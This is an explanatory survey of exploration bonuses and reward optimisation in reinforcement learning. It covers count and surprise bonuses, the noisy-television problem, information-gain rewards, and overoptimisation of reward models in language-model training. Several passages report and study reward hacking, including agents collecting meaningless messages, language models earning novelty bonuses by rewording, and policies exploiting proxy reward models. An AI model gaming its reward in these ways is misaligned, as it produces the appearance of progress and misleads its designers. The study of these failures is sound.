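Henaff and colleagues conclude that global counts work when the same feature values lead to reward in every episode. Episodic counts work when the rewarding values change between episodes, provided the agent has time to cover most values in one episode. Multiplying the two bonuses is reasonable when a designer does not know which case applies. In these experiments, it worked on all four tasks where they tried it, but it did not always match the better of the two bonuses. In photorealistic buildings that changed each episode, agents explored more with an episodic bonus alone.

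### Counting descriptions

Mu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*, tested descriptions in words as a feature. They used 13 tasks from MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, and MiniHack, a set of small tasks based on the dungeon game NetHack. Adding a bonus for new descriptions to NovelD improved its overall performance by 85 percent. They also adapted AMIGo, in which a "teacher" network sets goals for the agent, to set those goals in words instead of map coordinates. This version performed 47 percent better than the original.

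The researchers then replaced each description with an arbitrary number, so that the agent could tell descriptions apart but not relate "go to the red door" to "go to the blue door". This made no significant difference to the novelty bonus, so most of the bonus's benefit came from how the descriptions grouped states. The version with a teacher did benefit from the meaning of the words.

A fixed reward for every message failed. In the MiniGrid tasks, the agent needed only 6 to 12 of the 652 possible messages to succeed, so most of the reward went to irrelevant actions. A novelty bonus gives less reward for a message each time it appears, so an agent that has exhausted the easy messages has to look for others.

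Standard NovelD performs poorly on MiniHack because it counts the whole observation, which includes a clock, so no observation ever repeats. Henaff and colleagues found in 2022 that counting positions instead worked very well on nine navigation tasks and failed on seven tasks that required using objects, while counting messages did the reverse. Even a small change to a task, such as leaving the doors open at the start, could make counting messages fail completely, because the game no longer printed a message when the agent entered a new room.

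They proposed learning the features instead. Their method trains a network to work out, from two consecutive observations, which action the agent took between them. The network has little reason to keep details that the agent cannot affect, such as trees moving outside a window. If φ is the resulting list of features for the present state, the bonus is

bonus = φᵀ C⁻¹ φ

where C is a matrix that sums up the features of earlier states in the episode. The bonus is large when φ points in a direction that those states rarely covered. If each state has a single feature of its own, the formula reduces to one over its count, apart from a small correction. This bonus did better overall than the other methods on the 16 tasks and needed no hand-picked features.

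It still failed on the object tasks when the agent could use all 78 of the game's actions. Trying to pay a shopkeeper who isn't there produces a new message, and so does attacking an empty space. Agents with the message count learned to try such actions one after another, which earned bonuses without changing anything in the game. The learned features probably had the same weakness, because a message that reveals the agent's action helps predict it. The researchers removed the useless actions, but this required the knowledge of the task that their method was meant to make unnecessary.

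### Novelty bonuses in training language models

Sparse rewards are also a problem in training language models. In training on mathematics, a model often gets a reward only if its final answer is correct, and it tends to settle on a few ways of reasoning early on. The state is the text so far, and long texts almost never repeat word for word, so a count has to use some feature of the text.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried the hashing method. They converted each piece of reasoning into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its content, and counted how often each hash code appeared. Most answers fell into the same few codes or neighbouring ones, so nearly all looked familiar. The long codes used for Frostbite had the opposite problem, because they made everything look new.

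Dai and colleagues turned to *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable an answer is under the model that produced it. For an answer of T *tokens* (words or parts of words), the bonus is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens. This bonus could favour strange, low-quality text, which they identify as a form of reward hacking, so they limit it to a fraction of the size of the original reward and reduce its weight during training. For example, if a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1 and the limit is a quarter, an unusual wrong answer can score at most −0.75. The method raised scores by about 3 points on AIME, an American mathematics competition.

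If wrong answers score 0 instead of −1, the limit is a quarter of 0, so a wrong answer gets no bonus however original it is. A model that has never solved a problem would then get no reward for trying a new approach, which is when a novelty bonus should help most.

In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) use a second copy of the language model to estimate how often similar states have occurred. Each time a state occurs, their program flips a set of virtual coins, each scored +1 or −1, and trains a small network to predict the results from the copy's internal activations. Since the flips are random, the best prediction for each coin is the average of its flips for that state. After one visit the average is +1 or −1, so its square is 1. After n visits its square is 1/n on average, so the program can estimate the count from the network's output without keeping a table of past states.

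The bonus for a whole answer is the square root of the sum of these values over its tokens. If every token is equally new, an answer four times as long earns twice the bonus, whereas it would earn four times the bonus if each token had a separate bonus and these were added up. This slower growth matters because adding tokens is the easiest way for a model to produce something new.

Zhang and colleagues also filter the bonus to prevent what they call aimless exploration. They keep only the tokens with the highest values, and only where several occur in a row. In mathematics tasks without a code tool, they exclude any Python code the model writes, because it is irrelevant to the answer. They report better results than strong existing methods on mathematics and database queries, and more varied reasoning.

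Other designers have moved further from counting. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) calls counts simple but "unsuited to large decision spaces" and measures diversity with the model's internal representations. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) starts from the theory of count bonuses but rewards longer reasoning, on the idea that a model can explore several approaches within one answer. Length is a looser proxy for exploration than a count, because a model can lengthen its reasoning by repeating itself.

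There is less evidence of empty variety in language models than in games. Dai and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both describe it as a risk and guard against it, and the gains in accuracy suggest that it did not overwhelm training. But accuracy alone cannot show whether the extra variety was useful, because a model could earn some of its bonus by rewording a solution it already knows, as the NetHack agents did by collecting messages, and still get the answer right.

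### Choosing features and reading the logs

To choose features, a designer can compare two states and ask whether experience of one would teach the agent what it needs to know about the other. If it would, the count should treat them as the same. By this test, whether the agent holds a key is a useful feature, but the value on a random display is not. The designer should also ask whether the agent can change a feature without making any progress, because the agent will probably learn to collect novelty rewards that way.

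Some checks are possible before training. The designer can run the base policy for a while and plot how many visits each feature value receives, which is how Dai and colleagues discovered that their codes were too coarse. It is also worth running an agent that does nothing at all. Its bonus should fall steadily, and in Freeway this check would have exposed the problem with the traffic. During training, the logs can reveal several faults:

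| What the logs show | Likely fault | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every step is a first visit and the average bonus does not fall | The features are too fine, or include a clock or a random display | Remove the changing feature or use a shorter code |
| A few feature values receive nearly all the visits | The features are too coarse | Add a feature that separates states with different prospects |
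| The bonus stays high while the agent remains in one place | Something the agent is only watching keeps changing | Keep that feature in the policy's input but remove it from the count |
| New messages or phrases keep appearing but the task reward stays flat | The agent is producing variety that has no effect | Count changes in the task itself, or remove the useless actions |
| The agent does well on the first few maps and worse as new ones appear | A global count has used up the bonus for places that matter on the new maps | Use an episodic count, or multiply the two |

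Averages can hide these faults, so the designer should also list which feature values receive the largest bonuses. Mu and colleagues could do this easily because their features were sentences. Early in training, the bonus for messages such as "it's a wall" dropped quickly, while the bonus for messages about killing a monster stayed high. For a language model, the designer can do the same by reading the answers with the largest bonuses and checking whether they contain a new method or only new wording.

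The final comparison between agents trained with and without the bonus should use only the task reward, because the total score rises whenever an agent collects more novelty. *Automatic Intrinsic Reward Shaping for Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2023) automates this comparison. Its program switches between several bonuses and no bonus, favouring options that have recently had the highest estimated task reward and giving extra weight to those it has seldom tried. On three MiniGrid games, an agent that could turn its bonus off did better than one that always used it. However, the method needs some task reward to compare, so the designer has to rely on the logs until the agent first succeeds.

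## Checking that a novelty reward buys information

An agent with a novelty bonus can keep reaching new observations without learning anything from them. The NetHack agents that collected useless messages did so because the count included the wrong feature. Other bonuses reward uninformative variety by definition, and a designer can often discover this with a small calculation before training.

### The noisy television

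Many exploration bonuses reward surprise instead of counting visits. The agent has a model that predicts its next observation, and the bonus is the size of the model's error. Errors are usually large in unfamiliar places and shrink with experience, much as a count bonus does. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this bonus alone in 54 environments. In many of the games, the bonus largely agreed with the game designers' score.

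The bonus fails when part of the environment is random. Suppose the agent finds a television showing static. No model can predict static, so the prediction error never shrinks, and the agent can earn more reward by staying in front of the screen than by exploring. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that a tossed coin would attract the agent in the same way.

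Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that surprise has two parts:

average surprise = information gained about the environment + noise that no model can remove

Suppose an agent can toss two coins. One is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, and the other is known to be fair. The first toss of the two-sided coin carries one bit of surprise (the uncertainty in one fair toss), and all of it is information because the toss reveals whether the coin has two heads or two tails. Later tosses of that coin carry no surprise. Every toss of the fair coin carries one bit of surprise but no information about the coin, so an agent rewarded for surprise will keep tossing the fair one.

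Elmoznino and colleagues tested this with the code-breaking game Mastermind. In the ordinary game, an agent rewarded for surprise did about as well as one trained directly on the task. They then changed the game so that using one particular colour in a guess scrambled the feedback. In this version, the agent rewarded for surprise did worse than one that guessed at random.

Random network distillation, the method in Burda and colleagues' second paper, was meant to avoid the problem. A fixed network with random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. The numbers depend only on the picture now on the screen, with no element of chance, so the agent no longer has to predict what the television will show next. With this bonus and the game's own points, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms in Montezuma's Revenge.

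This method is weak against static, which hardly ever shows the same picture twice, so the second network keeps receiving unfamiliar inputs. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, added random noise that depended on the agent's actions to three MiniGrid tasks. Success fell to almost zero for agents using random network distillation, and also for agents rewarded for prediction error on learned features that leave out changes the agent cannot affect. Those features did not exclude the noise because the agent's actions altered it.

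The damage is sometimes milder. In a grid world in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent using random network distillation spent two to four times as long in the television room as an agent trained to reach a goal. Its success rate fell by about 11 percent when the television was added, compared with 8 percent for the other agent.

Noise distorts a plain count only if it enters the counted features, as it did when the agent counted exact screens that included a random display. Even a television with 50 pictures can then keep the agent watching for a long time, because after a hundred viewings each picture has appeared about twice and still gives a reward of about 0.7.

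People show a similar attraction. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) had people search a network of 61 linked pictures for cash prizes. Fifty of the pictures formed a region where most moves led at random to another of the fifty. Participants who had found only the smallest prize showed no sign of exploring less in the later rounds. A simulated agent that sought novelty behaved much as they did, whereas agents that seek information eventually stop seeking out randomness.

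### The alarm

A designer who can recognise the noise can leave it out of the count. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, consider what happens when useful and useless readings arrive through the same display.

A machine has an alarm that rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. When the machine starts, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes:

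- In *inspection* mode, the display immediately shows whether the alarm will ever ring, and then stays blank.
- In *play* mode, the display gives no such answer but stays on. The agent's buttons choose the digit it shows, 0 or 1, and a coin toss chooses the colour.

In both modes, every other reading after the first records whether the alarm is ringing. The agent knows from the start how the display responds to the buttons, so the only thing left to learn is whether and when the alarm will ring. Playing offers plenty of variety, but the agent learns nothing from it about the alarm beyond what the alarm readings show in either mode.

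Viteri and colleagues judge which of two policies gathers more evidence by asking whether a record of one policy's experience could stand in for a record of the other's. The first policy's evidence is at least as good as the second's if a fixed procedure, which may use random numbers, can turn the first policy's record into one with the same statistics as the second's. The procedure must work in every possible world with no information about which one is real, though it may use a longer record. If the conversion works only from the first policy to the second, the first *strictly dominates* the second.

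A procedure can convert a record from inspection into a record from play by copying the alarm readings, making up some button presses and tossing a coin for each colour.

The reverse conversion must produce the answer the display would have given at the start. After any finite silence, the alarm might still ring or might never ring. Suppose the conversion then writes "it will ring" with probability q. It is wrong with probability q if the alarm never rings, and with probability 1 − q if the alarm rings after the record ends. The larger of these is at least one half, so inspection strictly dominates play. For an agent that inspects with probability s, the unavoidable error is (1 − s)/2.

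### What a count bonus pays for

Suppose the agent gets a bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of times the current reading has appeared. There are four possible readings, one for each combination of digit and colour. A blank display and a silent alarm both give reading 0, and a ringing alarm gives reading 1. The agent earns 1 for the first reading in either mode, so it gets the same bonus for learning whether the alarm rings as for seeing a random digit.

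The two modes differ in what comes next. Over 100 steps in which the alarm never rings, an inspecting agent sees the answer once and then 99 zeros. The reward for those zeros shrinks over time, and the total reward averages 19.0.

An agent that plays throughout, always choosing digit 1, also gets 49 silent alarm readings, which earn 12.6. Each of the two colours appears in about 25 of its 50 display readings, which together earn about 17.2. The reading at the start adds about 0.4 on average, for a total of 30.2. (The agent could earn slightly more by sometimes choosing the other digit.) It therefore earns a bonus over 50% larger by skipping the one informative act than by doing it.

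The result also holds when the alarm might ring. Viteri and colleagues assign a probability of 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first opportunity, 1/8 to it ringing at the second, and so on. Averaged over these possibilities, play earns 30.6 and inspection earns 19.7.

They prove that for any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises this bonus skips inspection. An inspecting agent sees at most two readings other than 0, so it earns at most 2√H + 2 over H steps. Constant play earns at least 2√(2H − 4) − 4, which is larger when H is 64 or more. Both bounds are rough, so constant play may overtake inspection earlier. With no time limit, every policy has an infinite total bonus and an average of zero per step, so neither measure separates the two modes.

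This example depends on the choice being permanent. If the agent could inspect first and switch the display on afterwards, it would lose almost no bonus by learning the answer. Better features would also help, since a count that ignored the display's random readings but kept the answer at startup would give a slightly larger bonus for inspection. But the designer would have to know in advance which readings are uninformative, and in an unfamiliar environment that may be what the agent is supposed to find out.

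### Surprise and empowerment

Rewards for surprise fail in the same environment. The first reading carries two bits of surprise in either mode. After that, each display reading carries one bit in play mode, because of the coin toss, and none in inspection mode. Viteri and colleagues prove that the best policies under this reward always skip inspection, however much the designer discounts later rewards.

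*Empowerment* rewards an agent for being able to influence what it will observe. It is the largest amount of information that a sequence of the agent's actions could carry about a later observation. In play mode, the agent can always choose the next digit, which gives it one bit of empowerment at every display reading. In inspection mode, which the agent must enter to get the answer, the buttons have no effect, so its empowerment is zero. An agent that inspects with probability s averages (1 − s)/2 bits per step in the long run, which is highest when it never inspects.

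Viteri and colleagues use a smaller example to show the same fault in a reward for visiting a wide spread of states. One action reveals a hidden fact by moving the agent to the state that matches it, and the other moves the agent to a random state. The agent then stays where it is. The random move spreads the visits more evenly, so every policy that maximises the reward chooses that move and learns nothing about the hidden fact.

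These theorems concern the best policies under each reward. Viteri and colleagues point out that an agent still learning may gather more evidence than its final policy would. An agent that starts by choosing actions at random will sometimes inspect, and the records of those inspections stay in its training data. But it will inspect less often as it gets better at earning the bonus.

### Which information scores pass

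The obvious alternative is to reward *information gain*, the change in the agent's beliefs about which world it is in. Researchers have measured this change in several ways, and the choice affects the result. Suppose a possible world has probability q before an observation and p after it. Viteri and colleagues compare four rewards:

- Information: the sum of p × log₂(p/q) over all possible worlds
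- Brier: the sum of (p − q)²
- Hellinger: the sum of (√p − √q)²
- Absolute: the sum of |p − q|

All four favour inspection in the alarm environment when the designer discounts later rewards. To separate them, Viteri and colleagues use a second environment with four hidden bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. One action reveals all four bits at once, while the other reveals only the first three, one at a time. The table gives the total reward without discounting.

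| Reward | All four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3 |

The last two rewards are higher for the action that reveals less. The absolute reward is 1 each time the agent rules out half of the remaining possibilities, so three such steps give a total of 3, while ruling out 15 of the 16 possibilities at once gives only 1.88. An agent could therefore raise this reward by learning slowly. With the information and Brier rewards, the expected total depends only on the agent's beliefs at the beginning and the end, so splitting the same discovery into stages doesn't increase it.

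If there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability, both rewards are higher for a policy whose evidence strictly dominates another's. The alarm has infinitely many possible delays, so this guarantee holds only with a time limit or discounting. Without either, every policy eventually earns the same two bits, because an agent that skipped inspection becomes almost certain, after a long enough silence, that the alarm will never ring.

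The information must also be about something lasting. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a fair die. If the agent's uncertainty about the current state of the world includes the result of the next throw, each throw yields ln 6, or about 1.8 nats, of information, and the agent can keep throwing forever. The paper calls this "camping on a toy". A designer can prevent it by rewarding only information about how the environment works, such as whether the die is fair.

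Viteri and colleagues also define a score that measures how well one policy's records can replace those of others. It never misses a strict improvement, but there is no general way to compute it. Across 22 small sets of worlds, a simplified version produced better evidence than the Brier reward in 18, equally good evidence in two and worse evidence in two. An earlier benchmark showed no wins over the Brier reward, so the simpler information and Brier rewards remain reasonable choices where a designer can calculate them.

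### Remedies that work without a list of worlds

Outside small examples, no designer can list every possible world and update its probability after each observation, so practical methods instead estimate how much the agent's model is improving. In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed both a reward for prediction error and a reward for reducing it, which is a *learning-progress* reward. With the learning-progress reward, the agent earns 2 if training on a new corridor lowers its model's error from 5 to 3, and nothing if training on static leaves the error at 5.

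A single observation gives a noisy estimate of the improvement. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) therefore trains a second network to predict the average error that the previous version of the model would have made. The reward is the log of this predicted error minus the log of the current model's actual error. In a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places, the agent visited 1,434 when one wall showed random pixels, the best result among the methods compared. Without the random pixels, another method did slightly better.

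The drawback was clearer in MountainCar, where the agent drives a car up a hill. In the noisy version, the agent could choose an action that froze the car and produced random observations. The table gives the share of possible positions and speeds that agents reached, averaged over five runs.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
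| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error on learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Adding noise hurt learning progress the least, but without noise it explored less than several other methods. Its lead over model disagreement in the noisy version is also uncertain, because its results varied by about 15 points between runs. Hou and colleagues' proof that the reward tracks information gain assumes independent, normally distributed noise, which a television showing real programmes would not produce.

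In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) train a second network to estimate how much error will remain once the model has learned all it can, and subtract this estimate from the current error. They argue that learning how hard something is to predict is easier than learning to predict it, so the estimate should become useful early. They report faster learning than with counts, prediction error or random network distillation, but only in a small grid world.

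The designer can instead train several models on the same experience and reward the agent for observations on which they disagree. In an unexplored room their predictions differ, but in front of static they all learn to predict the same average picture, so the reward disappears. In Joseph and colleagues' noisy MiniGrid tasks, only the two methods based purely on disagreement kept succeeding. Their own method did better than the standard one because it subtracts what earlier steps in the same planned route would already have revealed. It requires several models, five in their experiments, and they tested it only with planned routes of about 15 steps. On one task without noise, a simpler bonus for varied states had about twice as many successes.

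In *Beyond Surprise*, Le, Do and colleagues (2024) reward an agent for encountering new kinds of surprise. A memory network learns to reconstruct the agent's prediction errors, and its reconstruction error is the bonus. The method relies on the network learning to reproduce random errors as well as familiar ones. In a maze where the agent could watch static at any time, adding the memory improved random network distillation by about 25 percent. With the memory, the agent scored 0.9 on average, compared with 0.85 for an agent with no bonus. None of the other bonuses tested in that maze beat having no bonus.

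The main objection to learning-progress rewards has long been the computation they require, because a designer may have to retrain the model to find out how much it improved. Elmoznino and colleagues tried to avoid this with a sequence model that adapts to observations in its input without retraining. Their reward measures how much worse the model predicts later observations when one earlier observation is hidden. It held up well in the noisy version of Mastermind, where the result of a guess doesn't depend on the guess before it. They also prove that when actions change what happens later, no reward based on a finite number of such predictions always equals information gain.

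Even a perfect measure of learning progress can reward an agent for learning the wrong thing. Viteri and colleagues imagine two buttons. One reveals a hidden fact about the world, and the other tosses a coin once and repeats the result for ever. Both buttons produce equally regular data for a program that compresses the agent's records but has no information about which button is which. For any such program, the buttons can be wired so that pressing the uninformative one is an optimal policy.

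### A test before training

A designer can build a small world with one informative action and one entertaining one, and calculate which earns more novelty reward. Suppose the world has a hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the agent permanently chooses one of the two actions at the start. *Read* shows the bit once and then a blank screen. *Watch* shows one of four pictures at random on every step. The agent's model already includes these probabilities.

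| Reward | Steps | Read | Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count bonus | 2 | 2.00 | 1.93 |
| Count bonus | 3 | 2.71 | 2.79 |
| Count bonus | 20 | 8.4 | 12.6 |
| Surprise, in bits | 20 | 1 | 40 |
| Information about the hidden bit, in bits | 20 | 1 | 0 |

The count bonus passes a test of two steps and fails one of three, so the designer should use the same number of steps and the same discounting as in the real task. It is also worth changing the small world in a few ways:

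- Let the agent read first and watch afterwards. If the reward then leads it to read, the danger is limited to choices that the agent cannot undo.
- Take the pictures out of the counted features, or replace them with noise that the agent's actions set off. This shows whether the reward depends on the designer recognising the noise.
- Hide four bits, and offer all of them at once or three in stages. A reward that favours the stages pays for slow learning.
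- Vary the amount of noise. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) tests a cheap estimate of learning progress on groups of examples with 0, 50, 67 and 75 percent random labels, and records which groups the estimate favours.

Where the noise source is placed also matters. In *AIXIjs* (2017), a source of random observations sits next to the agent's starting position. Two surprise-seeking agents stayed there and stopped exploring, while an agent rewarded for information gain explored normally. In a short trial, the agents might not have found a noise source in a far corner.

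After the calculation, the designer should train the real algorithm in the same small world and test whether its model predicts the hidden bit correctly. An agent that always reads will be right every time, and one that always watches will be right half the time. If the calculation favours reading but the trained agent watches, the definition of the reward is sound, and the fault is in how the program estimates the reward or in the learning algorithm.

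## Deciding how hard to optimise

A proxy that has passed every test so far will still differ from the true objective somewhere, and a stronger optimiser is more likely to find the difference. The designer therefore has to decide when to stop, since going on too long can turn a gain into a loss and stopping too early gives up improvement the proxy could still have produced.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

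The simplest optimiser for a language model is *best-of-n*. The model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. When n is 1, this is the base policy, and a larger n means harder optimisation.

The KL divergence of best-of-n follows from n alone. Rank all the answers the base policy might give by their scores, and let u be the position of an answer in that ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Under the base policy every u is equally likely. The best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the chosen answers. For the best of n, ln u averages −1/n, which gives

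KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Picking the best of 1,000 answers amounts to 6.9 − 1.0, or about 5.9, nats of optimisation. Once the number of answers is large, every tenfold increase adds about 2.3 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model can give only two answers, both equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the user draws. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1. This condition usually holds for a page of text but not for a one-word reply.

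Researchers often plot results against d, the square root of the KL divergence. If scores under the base policy are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy can raise the average score by at most σ√(2·KL), which is proportional to d.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both in improving the true score and in later reducing it.

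### The rise and fall of the true score

Researchers have to measure the true score repeatedly to find where it starts to fall, and human judgements are too expensive for that. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model in place of the true objective. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained models on human feedback. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout.

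The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. Two curves fitted the gold score well:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in the gold score over the base policy. The coefficient α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The second curve is infinitely steep at zero, so it is probably wrong for very small movements away from the base policy.

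Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats, and returns to zero at d = 5, which is 25 nats.

| Answers sampled | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 0 |

The peak is very flat. Any n from about 150 to 22,000 gives at least 96 percent of the best possible gain, and twelve samples give 75 percent. A designer using best-of-n on a curve like this doesn't need to find the peak exactly, and has little reason to draw many more samples for the last few percent.

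For reinforcement learning, let α be 1 and β be 0.4. The gain peaks where ln d = α/β − 1 = 1.5, so d is about 4.5, the divergence is about 20 nats and the gain is 1.8. The gain falls back to zero at about 148 nats. These coefficients are invented, so the heights of the two curves cannot be compared. In a training run without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. At that rate, training for twice as long as it takes to reach the peak would double d and, in this example, cut the gain from 1.8 to about 1.1.

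Gao and colleagues attribute the slower rise of the gold score to regressional failure and its later fall mainly to extremal failure, two of the four mechanisms of Goodhart's law. Extremal failure occurs here as the policy starts to give answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. This is an interpretation of the fitted curves, and the experiment didn't separate the two mechanisms.

Their study also cannot detect the damage from optimising for answers that only look right. Human raters sometimes prefer such answers, and the study treats the gold reward model's output as the truth.

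Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the item most. They argue that as n grows, the average true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. They state this for any bounded true reward, but it needs a further condition, for example that the average true reward at each proxy score changes direction at most once as the score rises. Suppose the good answers are those with proxy scores between the 40th and 60th percentiles or between the 99.9th and 99.99th. The answer with the highest proxy score is then good 20 percent of the time when n is 2, only 1.5 percent when n is 10, about 70 percent when n is 2,500, and almost never when n is 100,000, so a designer who stopped raising n at the first fall would miss the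 higher peak.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave higher peaks in the OpenAI experiments. Both coefficients changed smoothly with reward model size, so the researchers could predict the peak for a given size from the trend. More training data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Quadrupling the data clearly improved results, but going over the same data four times made no difference.

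Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data carry no information about the quality of any others. The best an optimiser can do is pick the best of the answers it knows about, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 ln N) above the average. If a fraction p of the answers is relevant to any one prompt, this gives

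gain ≤ σ√( 2 × the smaller of KL and ln(1 + 2pM) )

Movement beyond about ln(2pM) nats has no support in the data. The designer rarely knows p, so the formula cannot set a KL budget from scratch, but it suggests adding about 2.3 nats to an existing budget when the number of comparisons grows tenfold.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gain depends on the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). A straight line in √(ln M) explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation in the peak gain. A line in ln M fitted nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a new one, so the rule remains untested for reinforcement learning.

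The evidence on whether policy size matters is mixed. Gao and colleagues tested policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which reviews how safety problems change with model size, notes that this finding rests on only those two sizes.

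In a newer experiment, larger policies sometimes peaked after fewer training steps. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained models to write stories, using other language models as judges and a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, policies of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were still near their best when the run ended after about 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion one at about step 130, although the 8-billion policy reached the highest peak. Under judges that gave only a verdict, larger policies did better without this early decline. These results may be compatible with those of Gao and colleagues, who measured KL divergence rather than steps, because a larger model might cover the same distance in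 fewer steps. In either case, a number of steps that was safe for a small model may be too many for a large one.

The same experiment shows how the choice of stopping point can distort other decisions. When the judge was a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model that had not been trained for the task, the policy ended with a gold Elo rating of 542. (Elo ranks players by who beats whom, as in chess.) With a judge trained for the task, the policy reached 803 and then fell to 501. Someone comparing only the final policies would conclude that training the judge was harmful.

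The most accurate reward model did not produce the best policy. One reward model agreed with the gold model on 79.2 percent of test pairs partway through its training and on 82.3 percent by the end, but the earlier version produced the better policy. A designer therefore cannot use a reward model's accuracy to decide how much optimisation is safe.

### KL penalties and direct training

In the OpenAI experiments, a KL penalty did not remove the need to decide when to stop. Runs with different penalties all followed the same curve of gold score against divergence. The penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on that curve, much as stopping the run would have done. It also left a larger gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

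A penalty can be too strong. Raychev and colleagues tried five strengths. The weakest gave the highest gold rating, 1,122, while the strongest never exceeded about 380. In their smoothed records, even the run with the weakest penalty had moved less than one nat, so these runs may all have been on the rising part of the curve. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) found, in a test on the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2, that stopping when a detector flagged reward hacking worked better than a KL penalty, which had held the policy back.

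The same problem occurs without a reward model. *Direct alignment* methods train the policy directly on preference data, making preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three such methods on summarising Reddit posts, using models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the judge. Quality again rose and then fell as divergence grew. The reinforcement learning curve fitted the results well, though a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. When the constraint on divergence was loose, the models often peaked after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model diverged the most and deteriorated soonest. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not stop the decline.

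### When extreme errors are common

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) finds that whether a KL penalty can guarantee a good outcome depends on how often the proxy makes extreme errors. As in the regressional example, the proxy score is the true value V plus an error. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, and *light-tailed* otherwise. Human heights are light-tailed, while financial returns are heavy-tailed enough that a single day's return can outweigh the rest of the year's.

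Suppose V has a standard normal distribution, the error is independent of V, and the designer accepts only answers that score above a threshold. The table gives the average true value of the accepted answers.

| Threshold on the proxy score | Error is standard normal | Chance of an error above x shrinks as 1/x³ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 | about 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | about 0.03 |

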